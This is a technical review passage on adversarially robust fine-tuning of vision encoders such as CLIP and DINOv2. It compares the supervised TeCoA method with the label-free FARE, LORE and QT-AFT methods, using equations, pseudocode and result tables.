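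The methods give weaker results on larger networks and images. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, starting TRADES from ACL instead of random weights raised robust accuracy by 3.5 points on an 18-layer ResNet, but by only 1.3 on a wide ResNet. *ProFeAT* reports that DeACL still trails supervised training by a large margin, particularly on larger models. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, ASTrA reached 23.01% clean and 11.21% robust accuracy even after full fine-tuning with labels.

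### Pretraining followed by pseudo-labels

The two approaches work well together when there are very few labels. Jiang and colleagues pretrained an encoder with ACL on all the CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned it on the labelled images by ordinary training and used it to pseudo-label the rest. Finally, they went back to the pretrained ACL encoder and trained it adversarially on all the images with their labels or pseudo-labels.

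With 10% of the labels, this gave 76.66% clean accuracy and 51.09% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 70.79% and 50.43% for UAT++ without pretraining. With 1% of the labels, or about 500, UAT++ fell to 41.88% and 30.46%, while the pretrained version still reached 75.66% and 50.67%. With pretraining, 500 labels are evidently enough to train a usable pseudo-labeller.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with DynACL++ and tested it with AutoAttack. With 1% of the labels, it reached 76.77% clean and 46.95% robust accuracy, and with 10% it reached 78.34% and 48.56%. The supervised network in the table above reached 48.96% robust accuracy with all 50,000 labels.

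### Where labels return

The researchers trained the linear layers in that comparison on every label in the training set, so the classifier they tested depended on labels even though the encoder's pretraining did not.

Tuning can also use labels. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 4,000 labels, Uesato and colleagues used another 10,000 labelled training images as a validation set to adjust the learning-rate schedule. Someone with only 4,000 labels would have to choose the schedule another way.

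Selecting the unlabelled images also used labels. The classifier used to pick Uesato and colleagues' photographs was 96.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, which takes far more than 4,000 labels to achieve. Their result of 48.6% with 4,000 labels and web images therefore depended indirectly on many more labels. The same is probably true of Carmon and colleagues' finding that 8,000 labels and 500,000 unlabelled images beat 50,000 labels alone, because they chose the 500,000 images with a classifier trained to recognise the ten classes.

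AdvCL, another contrastive method, takes its pseudo-labels from a network pretrained on ImageNet. When Luo and colleagues replaced this network with one pretrained only on the CIFAR-10 images themselves, robust accuracy with a linear layer fell from 42.57% to 37.46%. About five points of the ImageNet version's accuracy therefore came from using another large, carefully chosen set of images.

Even without such help, the CIFAR-10 images remain curated when their labels are removed. The dataset's makers paid people to keep only photographs of the ten classes, reject line drawings and make sure that each picture showed one main object.

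Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that unlabelled data in general still carries human supervision, through the choice of images and the design of the training objective. Lao points to DINO, a family of self-supervised encoders, whose ImageNet accuracy dropped when its training set grew to include more generic pictures. Contrastive learning assumes that two crops of a picture show the same thing, which is reasonable for photographs with one object in the middle but less so for street scenes or microscope images. Mirroring pictures during training likewise assumes that their meaning stays the same, which is true for a cat but can be false for a road sign.

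One objection is that every learning method depends on human choices, so the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning is only verbal. Lao agrees that every method depends on such choices and proposes that researchers report them: which pretrained models they used, where the images came from, how they filtered the images, which image alterations they trained the model to ignore, and whether anyone tuned the method on the test data.

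"Supervision" in this sense includes both choosing a collection of images and labelling them. Choosing the collection takes much less effort per image, but it can matter as much as labelling. In the experiment with 4,000 labels, replacing CIFAR-10's hand-picked images with web images lowered robust accuracy by 5.5 points, while removing the labels from the hand-picked images lowered it by 1.4 points.

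## Fine-tuning a pretrained encoder without labels

Contrastive methods train a robust encoder from random weights for up to 1,000 epochs. It takes less compute to start with an encoder that already works well, such as CLIP's, and make it robust with a short run of adversarial training. TeCoA, the first such method for CLIP, needs a label for every image. FARE, which followed two years later, uses the original encoder's embeddings as targets instead of labels.

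### TeCoA

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, applied the supervised recipe to CLIP. Their method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), leaves the text encoder ψ unchanged and computes one text embedding for each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names. With the cosines fₖ(z) = cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ)) as class scores for an image z, the cross-entropy loss is

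L_TeCoA(z, y) = −log [ exp(f_y(z)) / Σₖ exp(fₖ(z)) ].

Both the attack and the update of the image encoder φ use this loss. CLIP's classifier normally divides the cosines by a small temperature first, as SimCLR does. Without that division, a class with a cosine of 1 would get a probability of only 0.3% if the other 999 classes had cosines of 0.

Robust accuracy rose by more than 31 points on average over ImageNet and 15 other datasets whose classes were not used in fine-tuning. Mao and colleagues also tried visual prompt tuning, which learns a small addition to the input and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. It worked better than fine-tuning when the loss used no text, but worse when the loss included text.

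TeCoA's results depend heavily on the training settings. Mao and colleagues trained a small CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, for ten epochs with two attack steps at 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues trained the same encoder for two epochs with ten steps, so both versions used 20 attack steps per image in total. Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 54.6% in the first version to 70.3% in the second, and robust accuracy at 1/255 rose from 35.8% to 53.2%. On 13 other datasets, average robust accuracy was 38.2% for both versions.

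### Two faults in the TeCoA loss

Schlarmann and colleagues criticise TeCoA for fitting the encoder to one fixed set of classes. Its loss compares images only with the 1,000 ImageNet class names, so it has no term to keep the encoder's image embeddings aligned with other text.

Suppose embeddings have three coordinates and the text embeddings of the training classes are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The image embeddings (3, 0, 4) and (3, 0, −4) both have cosines of 0.6 and 0 with these texts, so they give the same loss. But for a new class with the text embedding (0, 0, 1), the cosine is 0.8 for the first image embedding and −0.8 for the second. Training could swap the two image embeddings without changing the loss. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, and 1,000 class names may constrain all of them to some degree, but any change that separates those classes better still lowers the loss,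 whatever its effect on other classes.

The other fault is that the loss does not constrain the embedding's length. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) give identical scores. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but LLaVA and similar models read the encoder's raw output, and a change in length can make them perform worse. Retraining the layers that connect the encoder to the language model could fix this. Schlarmann and colleagues see no easy fix for the dependence on one set of classes.

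Two later methods still need labelled images but try to keep the encoder closer to the original. According to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), PMG-AFT penalizes class probabilities that drift from those of the original CLIP, and TGA-ZSR penalizes changes in which regions of the image matter most to the correct class.

### FARE, line by line

FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) removes the class names and the text encoder from training. Its loss for an image x is the largest squared distance by which an allowed perturbation can move the embedding away from its original position:

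L_FARE(φ, x) = max over z within the budget of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²,

where φ₀ is a frozen copy of the original encoder. The procedure is as follows.

```
given: pretrained encoder φ, unlabelled images x, budget ε,
       attack step α, number of attack steps K, learning rate r

φ₀ ← frozen copy of φ

for each batch of images x:
    c  ← φ₀(x)
    x′ ← x + random values between −ε and ε
    x′ ← clip x′ to [0, 1]

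    repeat K times:
        g  ← gradient of ‖φ(x′) − c‖² with respect to x′
        x′ ← x′ + α · sign(g)
        x′ ← clip x′ to [x − ε, x + ε], then to [0, 1]

    h ← gradient of the average ‖φ(x′) − c‖²
        with respect to the weights of φ, with x′ held fixed
    weights of φ ← weights of φ − r · h
```

The frozen copy supplies the target c, which replaces the supervised recipe's label y. Because c never changes, the encoder can't lower the loss by giving every image the same embedding, as a model can when both embeddings being compared change during training. The inner loop is ordinary PGD with a different loss. It attacks the current encoder φ, because an attacker would face that encoder, but it measures distance from the original embedding c. The last two lines pull the attacked image's embedding back towards c.

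If the original embedding is (3, 4) and the attack moves it to (6, 0), the loss is 3² + 4² = 25. An update that brings the attacked embedding to (5, 1) lowers the loss to 13. FARE controls length as well as direction. TeCoA's loss is the same for (30, 40) as for (3, 4) because they point in the same direction, but FARE's loss for (30, 40) is 2,025. FARE's loss also limits drift on clean images. The unaltered image is one of the allowed choices of z, so its embedding can't be further from the original than the worst attacked one.

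Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14, the large CLIP encoder used in LLaVA, on ImageNet without its labels. They trained for two epochs, with ten attack steps of size 1/255. Each image needs eleven passes per epoch, ten for the attack and one for the weight update, so two epochs over 1.28 million images take about 28 million passes. CLIP's original training took 12.8 billion, so the fine-tuning adds about 0.2%.

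The encoder outputs a vector for each patch of the image and one for the whole image, and FARE compares only the whole-image vector. Including the patch vectors took more memory without improving the results, even though LLaVA uses them. Replacing the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences changed accuracies by at most half a point.

The learning rate mattered more. On ViT-B/32 with a budget of 4/255, raising it from 0.00001 to 0.0001 improved robust accuracy on ImageNet by about five points but lowered clean accuracy on the other datasets by 4.2 points. Schlarmann and colleagues chose the smaller value because they wanted the encoder to keep working on other datasets.

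They also measured how far each method moved the embeddings of 500 ImageNet test images. The table gives the mean squared distance from the original clean embedding, first for the clean image and then for the same image under a 100-step attack at 4/255.

| Encoder | Training budget | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
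| TeCoA | 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

TeCoA's embeddings are fairly stable under attack, but they are far from the pretrained encoder's, even on clean images from the dataset it trained on. These distances combine changes in direction and length, so we can't tell from them which is worse. Training FARE with a larger perturbation budget makes its embeddings move less under attack but more on clean images.

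The same idea works for other encoders. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) applies it to networks that turn pictures into sequences of codes.

### Why the attack needs a random start

When training begins, φ and φ₀ are the same network, so the squared distance ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖² is zero at z = x. This is its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero. PGD steps along the sign of the gradient, so it would not move if it started from the clean image.

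For example, an encoder might map a single pixel z to 4z. If the original pixel value is 0.5, the target is 2, the squared distance is 16(z − 0.5)², and its gradient is 32(z − 0.5). The gradient is 0 at z = 0.5 and only 0.032 at z = 0.501, but PGD takes a full step from 0.501 because it uses only the gradient's sign.

Without a random start, the weights would hardly change either, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is also zero when the embedding equals its target. Only weight decay and rounding errors would change them. TRADES needs a random start for the same reason. TeCoA doesn't, because its loss on a clean image is almost never at a minimum.

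### What a small shift does to the cosines

FARE never looks at text, yet zero-shot classification compares image embeddings with text embeddings. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that if the image embedding moves only a little, its cosine with every possible text also changes only a little:

|cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ₀(x), ψ(t))| ≤ min( 2/‖φ₀(x)‖, 2/‖φ(x)‖ ) · ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖.

If an original embedding has length 10 and moves by 0.5, the bound is at most 2/10 × 0.5 = 0.1, so a text with a cosine of 0.30 before fine-tuning has one between 0.20 and 0.40 afterwards. The same bound holds for any text, including the names of classes that nobody considered during training.

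The proof takes three steps.

1. A cosine is the product of two vectors scaled to length 1. With the text vector fixed, it can't change by more than the distance between the two scaled image vectors.
2. Dividing both image embeddings by 10 gives the original a length of 1 and leaves the two 0.05 apart.
3. The new embedding's length may now differ from 1 by up to 0.05. Correcting it moves the vector by up to another 0.05, for a total of 0.1.

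The bound is about twice as large as necessary. Moving a vector of length 10 by 0.5 turns it by at most 2.9 degrees, so its cosine with any fixed vector changes by at most about 0.05.

Using the theorem's figure of 0.1, the predicted class is sure to stay the same if its cosine was more than 0.2 above every other class's beforehand, because its own cosine may fall by 0.1 while another class's rises by 0.1. Leads can be much smaller in practice, but class descriptions tend to resemble each other, and a smaller lead can then be enough because their cosines rise and fall together. If two texts have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, their embeddings, scaled to length 1, are √(2 − 2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.45 apart. The lead of one over the other can then change by at most 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045, so a lead of 0.05 is enough.

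None of this guarantees robustness. The theorem compares the two encoders on the same clean image. The inequality also holds with an attacked image z in place of x on the fine-tuned side, but using it requires the largest distance that any allowed perturbation can cause, and PGD finds a large distance that may not be the largest. A low training loss also describes only the training images, and the embedding of a new image may move further.

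The distances in trained encoders are also far above 0.5. FARE's mean squared shift of 47.6 on clean images corresponds to a distance of about 6.9, and an embedding would need a length of 138 for the bound to be 0.1. The theorem explains why keeping embeddings in place is a sensible goal, but measured accuracy has to provide the evidence that FARE preserves enough of them.

### The original encoder's mistakes

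FARE uses the original encoder's outputs as its training targets, even when they are wrong. The original ViT-L/14 misclassifies about a quarter of ImageNet's test images. If it places a picture of a wolf nearest to the text for "husky", FARE trains the encoder to place every attacked version of that picture there too, which makes the wrong answer stable under attack.

This resembles training on wrong pseudo-labels, which Uesato and colleagues found surprisingly harmless to robust accuracy. But a pseudo-labeller has learned from labels for the task. A pretrained encoder may not have, and if it can't do the task, a robust copy of it won't be able to either. CLIP, for example, classifies only 31.8% of images correctly on a dataset of aircraft models, and 52.0% on a two-class dataset of tissue slides, where guessing gives 50%.

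TeCoA can correct such errors on the classes it has labels for. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a TeCoA encoder and a FARE encoder together, with an extra loss through which each learns from the other, then merges their weights to try to combine the benefits of both methods.

### Lost accuracy at large budgets

At the start of training, the clean embedding matches its target exactly and the attacked one is very far from it. An update can therefore lower the loss greatly by moving the attacked embedding closer, even if it moves the clean one away. In *LORE*, Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) tracked clean accuracy during FARE training at budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. Accuracy dropped sharply in the first iterations, and more so at larger budgets. They suspect that the encoder loses much of its pretrained knowledge at this stage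 and then converges to a poor solution.

An obvious repair is to add a penalty for moving the clean embedding:

L_FARE(φ, x) + λ ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖².

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) combines the same two aims to protect the image encoders of robot-control models against adversarial patches. Khodabandeh and colleagues tried a range of values for λ on ImageNet-100 and found that each gain in robustness came with a large loss of clean accuracy.

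### LORE's constraint

LORE (Lagrangian-optimized robust embeddings) sets a limit on the clean shift instead of a price for it. The encoder should minimise the FARE loss subject to

‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ ‖φ₀(x)‖² for almost every image x.

With ρ = 0.1 and an embedding of length 10, the clean image's embedding may shift by a squared distance of at most 10, or a distance of about 3.2. The limit is relative to the embedding's length, so it is equally strict for long and short embeddings.

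Gradient descent can't enforce a limit directly, so LORE uses a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ(x) ≥ 0 that grows while an image breaks the limit and shrinks while the image is within it. The encoder minimises, and the multiplier maximises, the average of

‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖² + λ(x) · ( ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² − ρ ‖φ₀(x)‖² ).

A small network with two layers computes λ(x) from the original embedding φ₀(x). For each batch, training goes through these steps:

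1. Find the attacked images x′ with ten steps of PGD, as in FARE.
2. Update the encoder K times on the expression above, with x′ and the multiplier network held fixed. The usual K is 5.
3. Update the multiplier network once, raising λ(x) where the expression in brackets is positive and lowering it where it is negative.

In the example with a limit of 10, a squared clean shift of 14 is 4 over the limit, so λ(x) rises and the next encoder updates put more weight on moving the clean embedding back. If the squared shift is 6, λ(x) falls and the updates put relatively more weight on improving robustness.

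Unlike the fixed penalty, the multiplier changes during training and differs between images. Khodabandeh and colleagues found it highest in the early iterations, when FARE loses most of its clean accuracy. A single multiplier for all images can enforce the limit only on average, so small shifts on some images can offset large shifts on others. In their experiments, a single multiplier gave similar clean accuracy but clearly lower robust accuracy.

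Where the limit holds, no cosine changes by more than 2√ρ, a guarantee like that of Schlarmann and colleagues. For ρ = 0.1 this bound is 0.63, which is too loose to protect many predictions. In practice, ρ is a tuning parameter. Khodabandeh and colleagues trained ten encoders with different values and found that robustness rose and clean accuracy fell as ρ increased. Training doesn't enforce the limit strictly, so many clean embeddings exceed it at first, and the multiplier gradually brings them back within it.

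LORE takes more computation per batch than FARE. With ten attack steps, FARE needs 11 forward and backward passes. LORE needs about 20, because each of its five updates uses both the clean and the attacked images. Khodabandeh and colleagues report that LORE still often reaches a given robust accuracy in less time.

### LORE against FARE on CLIP

Khodabandeh and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with both methods and tested it on 13 other datasets without further training. The original encoder averages 64.0% clean accuracy on these datasets. Robust accuracy in the table is for attacks at 4/255.

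| Training budget | FARE, clean | LORE, clean | FARE, robust | LORE, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0 | 60.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 2/255 | 54.1 | 57.0 | 9.4 | 10.8 |
| 4/255 | 44.7 | 50.2 | 18.2 | 22.5 |
| 6/255 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 18.7 | 23.2 |
| 8/255 | 31.0 | 41.2 | 18.0 | 24.2 |
| 10/255 | 28.0 | 41.2 | 17.1 | 22.5 |

LORE is ahead in every row, and its lead in clean accuracy grows from half a point to 13 points. Training FARE beyond 4/255 isn't worthwhile here, since it lowers clean accuracy by as much as 17 points and raises robustness at 4/255 by at most half a point.

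The comparison probably overstates LORE's advantage over FARE at the smaller budgets, because Schlarmann and colleagues got better results from FARE with the same encoder, 13 datasets and two attacks. Their FARE encoder trained at 1/255 reached 60.5% clean accuracy and 38.0% robust accuracy at 1/255, compared with 60.0% and 35.6% for Khodabandeh and colleagues' own FARE run and 60.5% and 38.7% for LORE. Their encoder trained at 4/255 reached 48.6% clean accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy at 4/255, which reduces LORE's lead from 5.5 to 1.6 points in clean accuracy and from 4.3 to 0.6 points in robust accuracy.

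One possible reason is the number of weight updates. Schlarmann and colleagues used batches of 128 images, while Khodabandeh and colleagues used at least 448, which means far fewer batches per epoch. LORE also makes five updates on each batch, where FARE normally makes one. Khodabandeh and colleagues found that LORE does worse with one update per batch than with three or five. A fair test would give FARE as many updates as LORE.

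The gaps at 8/255 are much larger. On ImageNet-100, the CLIP encoder ViT-B/16 had 26.5% clean accuracy and 10.3% robust accuracy at 4/255 with FARE, compared with 70.5% and 37.8% with LORE. The convolutional encoder ConvNeXt-B had 61.6% clean accuracy with FARE and 72.2% with LORE. The robust accuracies reported for ConvNeXt-B can't all be right, because they are higher at 8/255 than at 4/255 for both methods, and an attacker with the larger budget can use every perturbation the smaller one allows.

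Both methods preserve embeddings mainly on pictures like those in the training set. At a training budget of 2/255, ViT-B/32's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures fell from 59.8% to 52.9% with FARE and 55.7% with LORE. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures, it fell from 46.1% to 18.4% with FARE and 23.0% with LORE. LORE's constraint applies only to the images it trains on, and ImageNet has few satellite pictures.

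### LORE on DINOv2

Neither method needs a text encoder, so both also work on DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder. Khodabandeh and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of it on ImageNet without labels. They measured accuracy with a fixed classification layer on top, which still works after fine-tuning if the embeddings change little.

| Encoder | Method and training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
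|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | FARE, 4/255 | 69.2 | 60.7 | 30.7 | 2.9 |
| Small | LORE, 4/255 | 77.3 | 60.8 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Small | FARE, 8/255 | 55.1 | 48.9 | 30.0 | 8.1 |
| Small | LORE, 8/255 | 75.1 | 55.9 | 36.8 | 13.7 |
| Base | FARE, 4/255 | 78.3 | 71.9 | 44.0 | 6.5 |
| Base | LORE, 4/255 | 80.2 | 73.5 | 49.6 | 11.2 |
| Base | FARE, 8/255 | 69.4 | 63.8 | 44.1 | 16.0 |
| Base | LORE, 8/255 | 80.5 | 65.0 | 48.5 | 21.8 |

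LORE has higher clean accuracy than FARE in all four comparisons, by 1.9 to 20 points. It is usually more robust as well, but on the small encoder trained at 4/255, FARE is more robust by 0.4 points against attacks at 4/255 and by 1.2 points against attacks at 2/255.

Much of LORE's gain in clean accuracy disappears under the smallest attack. On the base encoder trained at 8/255, LORE leads FARE by 11.1 points on clean images but by only 1.2 points at 1/255. On the small encoder trained at 4/255, the lead falls from 8.1 points to 0.1. The constraint holds the embedding in place only for the exact clean image, and the adversarial term alone governs slightly perturbed versions of it. Users still benefit when their images aren't attacked, and on CLIP, LORE also stayed ahead of FARE under ordinary noise and image compression.

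### Raising the budget gradually

Another fix is to start with a small budget, or none, and raise it during training. Pang and colleagues found that this hardly mattered for networks trained from scratch. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) reported that it matters a great deal for pretrained ones. They used the supervised recipe to fine-tune six ordinary pretrained networks on five small datasets.

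With a fixed perturbation budget, the networks were slow to start learning the new task. With a budget of 4/255, a Swin transformer began to improve after about 10 epochs on a dataset of everyday objects, 25 on car models and more than 30 on aircraft models. Training lasted only 50 epochs, and networks that began to improve later had worse final results. The paper attributes the delay to strong attacks distorting the pretrained features early in training, before the network can use them.

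Their schedule multiplies the target budget by a factor α(t) that depends on the epoch t:

α(t) = 0 for t < T₁, (t − T₁)/(T₂ − T₁) for T₁ ≤ t < T₂, and 1 from T₂ on.

They set T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. With a target of 4/255, epoch 20 therefore uses 8/25 of the budget, or 1.28/255. The table shows some of their results at 4/255.

| Network and dataset | Clean, fixed | Clean, raised gradually | Robust, fixed | Robust, raised gradually |
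|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, aircraft | 7.7 | 73.8 | 4.8 | 32.0 |
| Swin, objects | 80.0 | 85.4 | 57.2 | 56.4 |
| CLIP transformer, cars | 4.9 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 58.6 |
| CLIP transformer, objects | 31.9 | 74.8 | 15.5 | 46.6 |

The schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of network and dataset. The fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in nine of them at 4/255 and in two at 8/255. The test attack had only ten steps, so all the robust accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

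How gradually the budget rises matters most. When it jumped from zero straight to its full value, accuracy collapsed and usually never recovered. Raising it steadily from the first epoch to the last worked almost as well as the full schedule. Drawing a random budget for each epoch often failed because large budgets came up early. Networks that were already robust needed the schedule much less, and it made them more accurate on clean images but usually less robust.

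These experiments used labels and a new, randomly initialized classification layer that had to learn the task from scratch. FARE has no such layer, and its encoder's clean embeddings match their targets exactly at the start, so the delay Ngnawé and colleagues describe can't occur in the same form. Both methods damage pretrained features early in training, so gradually raising the perturbation size is reasonable to try with FARE, but how much it would help is unknown.

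In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) used FARE's loss to fine-tune models, built on DINOv2, that work out where a photograph was taken by finding the most similar picture in a database. They trained for one epoch without attacks and then raised the attack budget from 0.4/255 to 4/255 over five epochs. The training also used the pictures' known locations, so only the FARE term is label-free.

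When they removed that term, every version lost more than five points of clean accuracy compared with the original model. The most robust of these found the right place for 50.8% of attacked photographs but lost 11.1 points. An otherwise identical model with the term found the right place for 42.1% and lost no more than five points. They didn't test the gradual budget separately, so how much it contributed is unclear.

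The FARE term protected clean accuracy much less on unfamiliar scenes. One model lost 1.6 points on city photographs like those in training, but 17 and 21 points on two datasets with strong changes of season and light. Fine-tuning without any attacks accounted for at most 6.5 points of these larger losses. Kira and colleagues suggest applying the FARE term to pictures from the place where the model will be used, which is practical because those pictures need no labels.

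## Supervised and label-free fine-tuning compared

TeCoA pulls attacked images towards the text for their correct class, and FARE pulls them towards their original embeddings. Schlarmann and colleagues ran the closest comparison of the two. They used each method to fine-tune the same ViT-L/14 encoder for two epochs with ten attack steps, keeping the ImageNet images, optimiser, learning rate and batch size the same.

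### The closest comparison

They tested the encoders on ImageNet and on 13 other datasets, using the first two attacks of AutoAttack on 1,000 images from each. "Others" in the table is the average over the 13 datasets, whose labels neither method used in training.

| Encoder and training budget | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
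|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA is more accurate than FARE on ImageNet in every comparison at equal training budgets, by 5 to 6 points on clean images and 8 to 21 points on attacked ones. When trained at 2/255, it also beats the original encoder by 5.3 points on clean images, because it learns about the ImageNet classes from the labels while becoming more robust. FARE trains without labels, so it learns nothing new about those classes.

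On the other datasets, FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at both training budgets. At 2/255, over two thirds of that difference comes from four datasets with fine-grained classes (cars, flowers, pets and aircraft). On car models, for example, the original encoder scores 77.9%, FARE 70.5% and TeCoA 50.1%. ImageNet's class names hardly distinguish one car model from another, so TeCoA's loss does little to keep them apart.

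On the other datasets, neither method is consistently more robust. The encoders trained at 2/255 perform about equally against attacks of that size, but against 4/255 attacks TeCoA scores 27.0% and FARE 20.5%. Among the encoders trained at 4/255, FARE leads by 3.6 points against 2/255 attacks and by half a point against 4/255 attacks.

That half point comes from the PCAM dataset, which has two classes of tissue slide. The FARE encoder scores 50.0% on clean slides and 50.2% under both attacks, which is what a classifier would score by giving every slide the same answer, and no attack can lower such a score. Without PCAM, FARE averages 31.0% at 4/255 and TeCoA averages 30.9%.

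FARE's advantage is clearer when the encoders compared have similar clean accuracy. On datasets other than ImageNet, FARE trained at 4/255 has slightly higher clean accuracy than TeCoA trained at 2/255. Its robust accuracy is also higher, by 2.3 points against attacks of 2/255 and 5.4 points against attacks of 4/255. On ImageNet, this TeCoA encoder beats the FARE encoder on all three measures.

FARE's weakness against attacks larger than its training budget also appears on the smaller encoder ViT-B/32. After training at 1/255, FARE and TeCoA have almost the same average robust accuracy on the other datasets at 1/255 (38.0% and 38.2%), but at 4/255 FARE has 2.9% and TeCoA 9.6%. FARE's attacked embeddings still stay much closer to the original ones than TeCoA's, so this distance is a poor guide to robust accuracy. A small movement of the embedding towards the text for a wrong class can be enough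 to change the classification.

The language model LLaVA averaged 71.1 over two captioning and two question-answering tests with FARE's encoder and 61.6 with TeCoA's when both encoders were trained at 2/255. With encoders trained at 4/255, the averages were 65.0 and 55.2. Under attacks at 4/255, FARE's lead shrank to 1.1 points for the encoders trained at 2/255 and 2.3 points for those trained at 4/255. In OpenFlamingo, a similar model, the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 scored 1.4 points lower than TeCoA's under the same attacks.

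### Image tokenizers

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (February 2026) compares the two kinds of training on a different kind of encoder, the one in an image tokenizer. An image tokenizer turns an image into a short sequence of codes that other models can read. Its encoder computes a vector for each position in the sequence, and the tokenizer replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list called a codebook. The tokenizer in this comparison, TiTok, uses 128 positions and 8,192 codebook entries.

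The label-free method trains only the encoder, applying FARE's loss to the vectors before the codebook lookup and summing the squared distances over all positions. For the supervised method, the researchers put a classifier on top of TiTok and adversarially trained the whole model on Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. They then plugged each tokenizer into FuseLIP, a model that embeds images and text together, and tested it on two tasks that involve finding the right image given both an image and text.

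| Training | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, 2/255 | Two retrieval tasks, clean | Two retrieval tasks, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 0.0 | 69.2 and 71.8 | 5.4 and 7.4 |
| Supervised | 90.6 | 79.4 | 31.8 and 15.2 | 21.6 and 9.6 |
| Label-free | 84.2 | 64.4 | 58.0 and 60.4 | 48.0 and 42.2 |

Supervised training gives 15 points more robustness on its own task but ruins the tokenizer for retrieval. The figures in the label-free row are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for a smaller FuseLIP, except that the two retrieval tasks are in the opposite order, so this row probably comes from a smaller model than the first row. The difference on retrieval is too large for model size to explain.

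The labels may not have caused the damage, because the two models also differed in three other ways. The supervised model was trained only on Imagenette, about a hundredth of ImageNet, while the label-free one was trained on all of ImageNet. The training budgets were 4/255 and 8/255. Supervised training also changed the codebook and the classifier, and nothing kept the codes near the original values that FuseLIP was trained on. A fairer test would train both models on all of ImageNet, with the same budget and a frozen codebook.

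The researchers also report that a label-free training step took 1.17 seconds and a supervised one 2.56 seconds. They give these times per image, but at 1.17 seconds per image, one epoch of ImageNet would take 17 days, so the times are more likely per batch. The label-free step is faster because it sends gradients through 25.8 million weights instead of 68 million. A supervised method that trains only the encoder, as TeCoA does, would get most of the same speedup.

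Label-free training can use any collection of images, so the researchers tried CC3M, a web collection almost three times the size of ImageNet. The extra unlabelled images did not help here. With the larger FuseLIP model, training on CC3M gave 70.3% clean accuracy and 54.5% robust accuracy at 2/255, averaged over four datasets, compared with 72.2% and 55.2% for ImageNet. Their main comparison seems to show an improvement, but its CC3M figures match the larger model and its ImageNet figures match the smaller one.

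### Captions in place of class names

A class name describes only a small part of an image. In 2025, *Quality Text, Robust Vision* introduced QT-AFT, in which a captioning model first writes about 50 words on every ImageNet image. Training then adds a contrastive term like CLIP's to FARE's loss, which compares each attacked image with all the captions in its batch. People don't have to label anything, although the captioning model learned from human text.

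The researchers kept FARE's training settings and ran TeCoA and FARE on the same encoder, ViT-B/16. They also tested a version of their own method that uses class names instead of captions, which amounts to adding TeCoA's loss to FARE's. The next table shows accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on 16 other datasets, with both training and attacks at 4/255. The last column leaves out PCAM, where FARE again scores the same with and without an attack.

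| Method | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Others, clean | Others, robust | Others without PCAM, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 63.3 | 32.8 | 43.3 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE | 50.6 | 20.0 | 50.3 | 22.4 | 20.7 |
| FARE with class names | 58.0 | 26.9 | 49.7 | 23.3 | 22.2 |
| QT-AFT | 51.9 | 19.6 | 51.6 | 25.8 | 24.6 |

These results broadly agree with those of Schlarmann and colleagues. TeCoA is far ahead on ImageNet. On the other datasets, FARE's clean accuracy is seven points higher and the two methods are similarly robust. FARE has a small lead in robustness on those datasets, but it trails by 1.2 points when PCAM is left out.

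The third row is the most useful for anyone with labels for one task who wants to keep the encoder usable for others. Adding class names to FARE raised both clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet by about seven points and lowered clean accuracy elsewhere by only 0.6 points. Adding captions did not improve robustness on ImageNet, but raised it elsewhere by 3.4 points.

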